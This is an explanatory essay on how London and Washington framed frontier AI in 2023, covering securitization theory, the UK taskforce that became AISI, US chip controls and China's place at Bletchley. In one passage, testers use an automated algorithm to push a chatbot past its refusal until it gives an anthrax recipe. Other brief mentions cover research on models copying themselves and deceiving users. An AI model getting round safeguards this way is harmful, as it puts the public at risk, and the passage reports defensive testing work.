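# How London and Washington framed advanced AI in 2023, and why they differed

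## What the two framings claim and how to tell them apart

On 17 October 2023 the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives China's military modernization as the reason. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at a British summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). China agreed there to manage the risks of AI together with the United States, the European Union and others, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

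Both events concerned frontier AI, the term the British government adopted in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so rules about chips in practice regulate AI. Officials in both capitals saw the technology as a security matter but described the danger differently.

A government's framing of a problem is its account of what is in danger, from what or whom, and what people should do about it. In the shared-threat framing, advanced AI endangers all countries, including rivals, and they should manage the danger together. In the rivalry framing, states are competing over advanced AI, and the main danger is that a rival gets ahead. Someone can hold both views, since a technology might endanger everyone and also give a large advantage to whoever masters it first. The views are harder to reconcile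 when a government has to act, because the first is a reason to include China in talks and the second is a reason to keep the best chips away from it.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Scholars of international relations use securitization theory to explain how such definitions take hold. Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures, meaning steps that ordinary politics would not allow. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book. A speaker, usually one with some authority, tells an audience that something it values (the "referent object") faces a threat to its existence, and asks for exceptional measures to protect it. The issue becomes a security issue if the audience agrees. Otherwise, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

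E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses the example of President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of November 2015. Hollande declared that France was at war with the Islamic State group, which he said had attacked it for being a country of liberty. He ordered border controls and a state of emergency, and both took effect. Analysing his speech as a securitizing move does not require doubting that the attacks took place. Likewise, one can call a warning about AI a securitizing move and still think the warning is right.

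The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Its founders wrote that an issue is securitized only when the audience accepts it as a security issue, but they were vague about how to tell when that has happened. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, and a leader can get one without the other. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but still got a formal mandate through a vote in Parliament.

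In most cases of securitization, the referent object is a state. Macrosecuritization is securitization on a larger scale, in which the speaker wants to protect humanity or the whole international order. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term and also gives a reason to expect such attempts to struggle: states easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker on behalf of something as large as humanity has difficulty finding an audience. Part of the difficulty is that no parliament of humanity exists to adopt the measures, so they depend on agreement among the major powers, which may be casting each other as threats. The rivalry framing is ordinary securitization, while the shared-threat framing is an attempt at macrosecuritization and therefore starts at a disadvantage.

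### Threats and risks

A danger can be framed through threat logic or risk logic. In threat logic, the speaker names an adversary, insists that time is short and asks for exceptional means of defence. In risk logic, the speaker describes a hazard, a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm, and calls for precautions such as tests, safety margins, monitoring and permanent rules. Governments use threat logic to prepare for invasions and risk logic to prepare for earthquakes. Olaf Corry worked out the distinction for climate policy in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*.

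Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied it to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They labelled passages by theme in twenty-five American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press, then counted the labels. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all labels and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it and the president, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. These figures depend on the choice of labels and measure vocabulary rather than policy, but the gap between the two official documents from Washington is wide.

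Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attributed the gap mainly to mandate, since a national security commission's job is to look for adversaries. They also considered the party in power, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they found too few texts to tell whether party made a difference.

Threat logic and risk logic differ over the kind of danger, while the rivalry and shared-threat framings differ over who faces it. Threat logic often goes with the rivalry framing and risk logic with the shared-threat framing, but risk logic can appear with either. Biden's order treats AI as a hazard to manage and seeks to protect American security. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced statements in similar risk language on behalf of all humanity.

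### Four questions

To tell the framings apart in a particular case, one can ask the same four things each time:

1. What does the speaker say is in danger?
2. From whom or what?
3. What remedy does the speaker propose?
4. Whom does the speaker invite to take part?

The first three follow the parts of securitization theory. The fourth matters here because a government can speak of humanity and then leave its rival off its list of partners.

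The best-known warning of 2023 came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors at Chinese universities. Leaders of Meta had not signed.

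The sentence fits the shared-threat framing almost completely on all four counts. The whole human species is in danger, with no country singled out, and the danger comes from AI itself, not from an enemy. As a remedy, "mitigating" and "priority" commit nobody to anything, though in the press release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and an effort on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear war. "Global" means that all countries should take part, and the Chinese signatures support that reading.

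The sentence's logic is harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it threat-based macrosecuritization, because it speaks of extinction, sounds urgent and puts AI beside nuclear war. But they also say that threat logic usually has a clear antagonist. The sentence has none, and "mitigating the risk" is the ordinary language of risk management, so it probably combines the logics of threat and risk. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* points out that apocalyptic talk about climate change has rarely led to exceptional measures and has mostly ended in piecemeal, technocratic ones. Grave language about AI, even from a prime minister, can likewise lead to measures as modest as a testing programme.

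The second example comes from the NSCAI's final report, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) summarised when it appeared that March. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, introduced the report to Congress and the president in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China," they wrote.

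This framing focuses on danger to the prosperity, security and welfare of the United States, and to its technological lead. The two men saw that danger as coming from China, and they took seriously its ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. They also worried about criminals and terrorists, but their talk of "winning" implies an opponent rather than a hazard, and that opponent is China. They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing, $40 billion for federal AI research, and armed forces ready to use AI by 2025. They invited allies, new partners, fellow democracies and American industry to join the effort.

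Even so, just before that sentence Schmidt and Work recommended racing together with partners towards goals that benefit humanity, such as discovering vaccines. A document rarely contains only one framing, so it is worth asking all four questions about it rather than stopping at the first striking phrase.

### Why speeches are not enough

Different public appearances by the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, would fit different framings. When she announced the new chip restrictions on 17 October, she told reporters that they protected technologies with clear implications for national security or human rights, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). Fifteen days later she was at the British summit at Bletchley Park, where a photograph in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) shows her listening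 to Wu's speech with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

Governments that describe the dangers of AI in similar terms may act quite differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and sets out to explain why their talk is similar while their practice follows their own institutions. Spending, rules and guest lists therefore provide evidence that speeches cannot. A budget shows which danger a government will pay to reduce, and a guest list directly answers the fourth question. Rules differ in whom they bind: an export rule restricts what a rival may buy, while a testing rule applies to developers at home.

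Policy also helps show whether an audience has accepted a securitizing move. Some scholars treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, although *‘Securitization’ revisited* cautions that policies change by degrees, which makes this test less reliable than it seems.

One measure can serve both framings, so what a government did has to be read together with the reason it gave and the partners it chose. If the American government made AI companies guard the files that contain their most advanced models so that China could not copy them, the motive would be rivalry. But the same protection would also keep the models from terrorists, and, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue, everyone would be safer for it. Similarly, a rule made for safety could happen to slow down a competitor.

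Politicians within each capital also disagreed with one another. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects American statements similar to those made at Bletchley. Representative Don Beyer, for example, said that Congress must not ignore thoughtful people who feared the end of humanity, even if the chance were one in a thousand. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for such statements, so their collection shows that these views existed in Washington but not how much influence they had. In London, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called Bletchley Park a fitting place for "the world to come together" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), while some politicians in his own party had opposed inviting China. The comparison is therefore about which framing governed policy, meaning the one each government followed in binding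 decisions that required sacrifices when the two framings conflicted.

Why one framing prevails in one capital and not the other is a separate question, and one well-known family of answers is structural. A structural explanation attributes a state's actions to its position among other states and leaves aside its leaders, ideas and domestic politics. It usually starts from the absence of any authority above states that could protect them, as in the work of Kenneth Waltz that E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* cites. On this account, Washington would have seen a rivalry in AI whoever was president, because China was in a position to challenge the United States.

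### From October 2022 to November 2023

The main events fell within about thirteen months. The first chip controls came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and well before the extinction-risk statement, so American rules already followed the rivalry framing when the debate about catastrophic risk reached governments.

- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department releases its first broad controls on advanced chips for China.
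- April 2023: The British government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renames the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had warned of "godlike AI" and wanted to stop the race towards it, as *Taking control* (2023) recounts.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction-risk statement.
- 17 October 2023: The Commerce Department tightens the chip controls.
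- 26 October 2023: Sunak gives a speech on AI. Its message, in the summary that UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives, is that Britain must tackle the risks if it wants the benefits.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: The two-day summit opens at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, China and the United States among them, sign the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union, by the count in *AI Safety in China #4*. The declaration describes many of the risks as "inherently international in nature".
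- November 2023: The British government turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

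## How the Frontier AI Taskforce turned London towards catastrophic risk

In the spring of 2023, British AI policy was aimed mainly at growth. By November, the government had a permanent institute that tested the most advanced models for catastrophic dangers. The institute grew out of a unit that ministers had set up to make Britain competitive. According to official papers, the unit's purpose changed between late May and mid-June.

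### Growth first

The UK government set out its growth policy on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote that she wanted Britain to be "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology". Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, each in its own field, and ministers did not intend to pass a new law at first.

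Foundation models, which include frontier models, posed a particular difficulty for this plan. Developers train them on vast amounts of data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The government admitted that no single regulator was likely to cover them, and it mentioned a possible legal duty to report models above a certain size. But it concluded that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action", because this might stifle innovation. Tech Monitor reported that groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the white paper for paying these models so little attention.

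The government's March white paper already mentioned catastrophic risk, in a box about risk assessment. The government planned a central team to monitor risks that fell between regulators' remits, including those of "high impact but low probability". The first example of these was "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In the same box, the government added that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk.

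The taskforce had a separate origin, in security policy. Ministers first announced it that March in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), a review of security, defence and foreign policy, and the April announcement added the funding. Sunak's foreword to the review discusses competition between states, the threat from Russia, and China's readiness to use "all the levers of state power" to become dominant. According to Tech Monitor, the new unit was to have a mission "focused on advancing the UK's AI capability". The AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) describes a December 2022 memo in which the council, a group of outside advisers to the government, had already urged ministers to build national capability quickly. Given these origins, the taskforce might well have focused on competing with other countries in AI.

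On 24 April Sunak and Donelan gave the unit, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, its first £100 million. Their press release, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* safe AI, promised "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology under the government's own control, and a country "globally competitive in this strategic technology". The money was to pay for foundation model infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Donelan said that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in making such systems safe and reliable, because the public and business would then trust AI enough to adopt it. The press release does not mention loss of control or mass casualties.

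### Twenty-five days in May and June

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Existential risk, which the white paper had covered in a text box, now appeared in a statement from the prime minister. The older aim remained, though. The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce on better public services, and safety came after that. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), emphasises growth and Britain as a "science and technology superpower".

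Accounts of the first meeting differ on who brought up the risks. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said it began with polite talk of economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the extinction-risk statement, which the Center for AI Safety did not publish until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak had seen it early or someone has confused two events. But in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them".

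Sunak also got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release, according to TIME. He announced the promise at a technology conference in London in June, where he said "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government now put safety first, saying the unit would "lead vital AI safety research" before mentioning opportunities in the same sentence. It dropped the word "sovereign", but said the unit would still "help build UK capabilities in foundation models". Hogarth called AI safety a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

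Several things happened in those weeks, and the documents do not show which mattered most. The company heads had spoken to Sunak, and the extinction-risk statement had appeared. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its reply to the white paper, that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March. The government had also decided to hold a summit on AI safety in the autumn and needed something to show there. The June press release ties the taskforce's research to the summit.

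### A start-up inside government

Ministers modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. They therefore gave it an outside chair who had the authority to decide quickly and reported directly to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. The unit took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, the day it published its first progress report. In that report, Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the American officer who ran the programme to build the atomic bomb (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

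Securitization theory focuses on exceptional measures. The taskforce's hiring speed and its line to Downing Street were unusual for a civil service unit, but its legal position was ordinary. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and spent money under the normal Treasury controls, and ministers answered for it in Parliament.

In September, Hogarth described the taskforce's mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Evaluating a model in this sense means finding out whether it can do something dangerous, such as help an attacker break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold. In a demonstration for The New York Times, testers at the institute that succeeded the taskforce asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions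 and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had three years of it. Hogarth measured progress by his team's combined years of experience, which reached 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) issued its second report. This is an odd measure because a few senior recruits can raise it sharply, and neither report gives the number of researchers. In May 2024, the unit's successor, now called the AI Security Institute, reported having more than 30 technical researchers.

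By the end of October the taskforce also had eleven partner organisations, including ARC Evals, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had already examined whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Apollo Research studied whether models deceive their users and developers. The taskforce worked on less dramatic harms too. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came to design tests of social effects, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team on ethics and accountability at Twitter, joined to study harm to society. For the November summit, the researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

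### What "access" meant

The companies had promised "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable thing these companies own. The companies refused. They had spent millions protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask for them too.

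Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and they dropped the request. Some privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Officials still worried that a company might watch the tests on its own computers and adjust its model to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or ask individual testers who they were.

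By January 2025 the British testers had examined 16 models, at least three of them before public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By December 2025 the total was over 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The agreements worked in that the companies gave the testers access. But that access still depended on the companies' goodwill, and the talks over model weights had shown officials how little they could insist on.

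### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become AISI, a permanent body, and the government published its founding paper on 2 November. Donelan opened the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet satellite alarmed Americans in 1957 because a rival had launched it, whereas Donelan described people surprised by "a technology of our own creation". AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

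The division of labour is better evidence of the turn than any of these phrases. AISI took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. In April those two jobs had been the main purpose of the £100 million. That autumn a minister still told Parliament that the money was to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI", but in the founding paper the government counted the same £100 million as funding for AI safety, more than any other country was providing. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a newsletter that November, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, that the unit's purpose "has always been the same", namely to deal with AI risks, but the April press release contradicts this.

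Competitiveness remained a government aim, partly as a justification for safety work. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that AISI would deepen Britain's stake in "this strategically important technology" and make people readier to adopt it. The government also pursued competitiveness separately from the taskforce. In March it had set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research, nine times the taskforce's funding.

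Applied to April and to November, the four questions give different answers:

| | April 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger? | Britain's growth and its place among the leaders in AI | "The UK and humanity" |
| From whom or what? | Falling behind; public distrust of AI | Sudden advances, misuse by criminals or other attackers, loss of human control |
| What remedy? | Infrastructure, pilots in public services, reliable models | Tests, research and shared information, with no new law |
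| Who takes part? | British government and industry | AI companies, researchers and other governments |

The November column fits the shared-threat framing and follows risk logic. The government wrote of an "early warning system" and of a challenge to all of humanity, and named no enemy state. The last row shows a narrower reach than this language suggests. None of the taskforce's eleven partners was Chinese, and the founding paper mentions "international partners" without identifying them. The direct offer to Beijing came with the summit.

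### Intelligence officials on the board

Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board worked in national security. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and Alex van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI under human control; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor; and Matt Clifford, who was also preparing the summit for Sunak. Keast-Butler and Collins were still advising AISI in May 2024.

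London, like Washington, was therefore treating AI as a security matter in 2023. Contrasting British "safety" with American "security" overlooks this. Hogarth explained the officials' presence by saying that some risks of frontier AI "touch areas of national security", and gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. Either could come from a criminal or a terrorist as well as a hostile state. When the unit was renamed, Computer Weekly reported that it would look for systems that endangered "public safety and global security".

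There was also a practical reason, which is that testers can only tell whether a model reveals something useful about building a weapon if they already know the secret. Donelan told the Lords committee that only governments could run such tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge and could get a private company into legal trouble. The same people and tests would have served a government that was mainly worried about China, so the board's membership is weak evidence for either framing. It does show that London could switch between the two framings without building anything new.

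### No powers, and more money than Washington

The government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator". It could not order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. No law obliged frontier developers to submit to its tests, and the government wrote only that it "will seek" the access the companies had promised to the taskforce. The New York Times reported that the institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026 and that its researchers did not learn how the companies had trained their top models.

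A British law might have had limited reach anyway. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. TIME adds that a British government hoping for growth has reason not to annoy firms that can invest elsewhere.

The British unit had much more money than its American counterpart, which dates from the same time, but the usual comparisons overstate the lead. In January 2025 TIME put British funding at around ten times the American level, based on the £100 million, which was a sum to start the taskforce and not a yearly budget. In 2026 The New York Times compared £360 million of British government backing, about $480 million, with roughly $10 million that year for the American body. That British figure is also a total over several years. Even spread over a decade, it would come to about $48 million a year, nearly five times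 the American amount, from a much smaller economy. The founding paper had promised to keep AISI's funding at its 2024–25 level every year until 2030, as long as the need continued.

This spending is the best evidence that the shared-threat framing had taken hold in London, because ministers diverted the money from something else they wanted. The evidence is still fairly weak, since paying for tests that companies agree to undergo doesn't lose any company a sale or require anyone to give up an advantage. Up to November 2023, the taskforce had not forced ministers to choose between safety and Britain's position in the industry.

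### Who set the agenda

Critics objected that the companies and a small group of like-minded advisers had told the government what to worry about. Some evidence supports this view. Downing Street picked up the language of existential threats from a meeting with three company heads. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Christiano had led a research team there. Companies may also prefer a debate about future catastrophes, with voluntary tests as the remedy, to laws about the products they sell today.

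Some of the evidence points the other way. Officials had listed existential risk in March, before the meeting, and if TIME's sources are right, it was Sunak who changed the subject while his guests were talking about opportunity. The government then asked for the model weights, which no company wanted to give. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in foundation model companies before he started. That promise turned out to be costly, as Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. The sale dealt with his financial interest but could not widen the circle of people he knew and trusted, which had worried critics at least as much.

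The government's main reply was that the state needed to be able to test models itself, whoever had first suggested the idea. Until 2023 only the companies could test the most capable models thoroughly, and they stood to profit from releasing them. Hogarth wrote in September that without a neutral third party there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same image in 2026. Leung told TIME that "there aren't really legitimate sources" of decisions about such a technology apart from governments.

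That is a strong argument for having testers but a weaker one for the choice of what they test, since a state laboratory can check whether a model makes biased loan decisions as easily as whether it helps with pathogens. AISI's founding paper included bias, privacy and the effects on democracy among its early priorities, alongside weapons and loss of control. By 2026, according to The New York Times, the institute was working on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, which were much closer to what had alarmed people in May 2023.

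Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the tests make AI safer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the models' safeguards, says companies try to fix what his testers find and report back. But AISI often publishes neither its results nor what the companies did about them, citing security and intellectual property.

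## The invitation to China and the Bletchley summit

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting President Biden in Washington, and gave no sign that China would be there. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, announced a meeting of "key countries", leading companies and researchers, and quoted Sunak as saying Britain would "stand together with our allies to lead the way". Downing Street told reporters the summit was for "like-minded countries", according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*. Asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, the prime minister's spokesman said no, and talked about how countries could deal with the technology "globally".

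The wording suggested a meeting of allies but didn't rule out anyone else. Some researchers wanted China to attend. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, Garfinkel and Heim suggested that the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into the global governance of AI.

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing on 30 August (China Daily, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*, 2023). No British minister of his rank had been there for five years. He argued that isolating the world's second-largest economy would be a mistake, and that Britain needed Chinese help with problems such as climate change. In September he confirmed that Britain had invited China to the summit. He said in a statement that Britain could not protect its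 public from the dangers of AI while excluding a leading AI country (quoted in VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*).

Cleverly was therefore defending the invitation as a way to protect Britain. He spoke of the British public rather than humanity, and argued that no country could contain the dangers of AI while a leading developer stayed outside the talks. A politician who cared only about national security could accept that argument.

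The invitation came at an awkward time. The public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat", while Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge". In the same month as the invitation, the Guardian reported that he was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit because of the spying allegations. *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeated the report and quoted a Chinese security scholar who complained of a "small circle" of American allies.

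### The dispute among Conservatives

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and wrote to him on 26 October asking him to withdraw it (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and had used technology to oppress millions of people. She also argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its attitude to international law.

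Truss's third argument relied on the precedent of Oliver Dowden's 2020 decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G phone networks. Dowden was digital secretary at the time and had since become Sunak's deputy. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes Truss as writing that concerns like hers had weighed heavily in that decision and "should have informed decisions about invitations to the Bletchley Park summit".

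Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had also pushed for a tougher China policy, called the invitation "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would find out what everyone was doing and then go its own way, but he didn't want to shut it out before the conversation had begun. He also expected open and closed societies to compete to win "countries in the middle", such as India, over to their approaches to AI.

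Truss's prediction about compliance matters only if an agreement imposes obligations, but Sunak wanted a statement from China about the nature of the risks. The Huawei comparison is loose because the equipment would have stayed in British networks for years, while a delegation would visit for two days. Her point about aims is stronger. A government that wants AI for social control may well use "safe" to mean something different, such as a model that never criticises the authorities. It could still fear a model that nobody controls, or a terrorist using one to make a pathogen, and those were the dangers on the agenda.

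Sunak had defended the invitation earlier the same day at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers: easier-to-make chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, crime and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", a loss of human control over AI. He quoted the extinction-risk statement in full, then told people not to lose sleep over it, since some experts thought it would never happen. He proposed government testing, a summit and investment. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

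He introduced the subject of China by remarking that "AI does not respect borders". He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was right even if it was not easy. He did not address whether China shared British aims or would keep its word. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, came closer to an answer in City A.M.'s *UK minister*. He said the world could not have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another method everywhere else, because "that would not be safe". If a dangerous model could cause harm far from where it was built, Britain had an interest in how Chinese laboratories tested their models, whatever it thought of the Chinese government.

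### What the allies thought

Japan reportedly told Britain that it would not support inviting China until the G7, the group of large rich democracies, had reached some agreement of its own on AI. This account comes from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which summarised a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei citing Japanese and British government sources. The alternatives under discussion reportedly included separate meetings, one of them for G7 leaders only. Japan held the G7 presidency that year and had launched the group's talks on AI in Hiroshima in May, so it had its own interest in the G7 agreeing first, apart from its view of China. A Chinese scholar quoted in the Global Times article attributed the objection to Japan's wish to be Asia's only voice on AI.

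Washington's opinion of the invitation is harder to establish. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quoted several outside experts on the invitation but no American official for or against it. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), written two days before the summit, described an "underlying expectation" that Britain would align more closely with the American approach to China. It also said that the invitation might look like a contradiction, but this is an analyst's reading of the alliance, not evidence that Washington protested.

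American conduct is better evidence. The White House announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would attend during the argument in London over China, and the Commerce Secretary shared a stage with the Chinese vice-minister. The United States signed the same declaration as China. Washington was evidently willing to tolerate China's presence, but it might have done so as a courtesy to the host or because the summit offered China nothing of value.

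### The terms of China's attendance

China accepted the invitation, but its attendance remained uncertain. Dowden said on 26 October that the government would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. Chatham House attributed the uncertainty to Beijing leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, particularly because Washington had tightened its chip controls on 17 October. On the day before the summit, The National (2023) expected Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, to attend with representatives of the Foreign Ministry, companies and universities.

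The Chinese delegation took part openly on 1 November, when Wu spoke in the opening session and his government signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its role on the second day is less clear. Forrest and Devlin had written beforehand that Chinese officials would not be invited that day, while Asian Lite (2023) reported that they were invited on both days but not to a meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. On 2 November Sunak chaired a session for what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives" of governments. Wu was not on the British list of participants or in the group photograph. But the next day his ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

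The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British hosts, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The accounts could be reconciled if the day had more than one session. Michelle Donelan was due to lead ministerial meetings while Sunak convened his smaller group, so Wu may have sat with the ministers and missed the session with the leaders and companies. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post also said the Chinese officials were present on both days but left out of one meeting on safety and security. Reuters, however, treated the meeting that Wu's ministry described and the one that Sunak chaired as the same, and neither government clarified the matter.

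Rank could partly explain this, since Wu was junior to the others present, who included Harris and the president of the European Commission. Dowden had given a more political explanation on the first day. Some sessions were for "like-minded countries working together", he told Bloomberg TV, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". He was reusing the phrase "like-minded countries" from June, this time to describe part of the summit.

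### What Wu said and why Beijing came

Wu called for an "open, fair, and effective" international framework for governing AI, according to Gale and Xing (2023) in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, highlighted two other points to Henshall. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them. China benefited from that practice, while some people in the West had begun to worry that it made misuse easier. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls.

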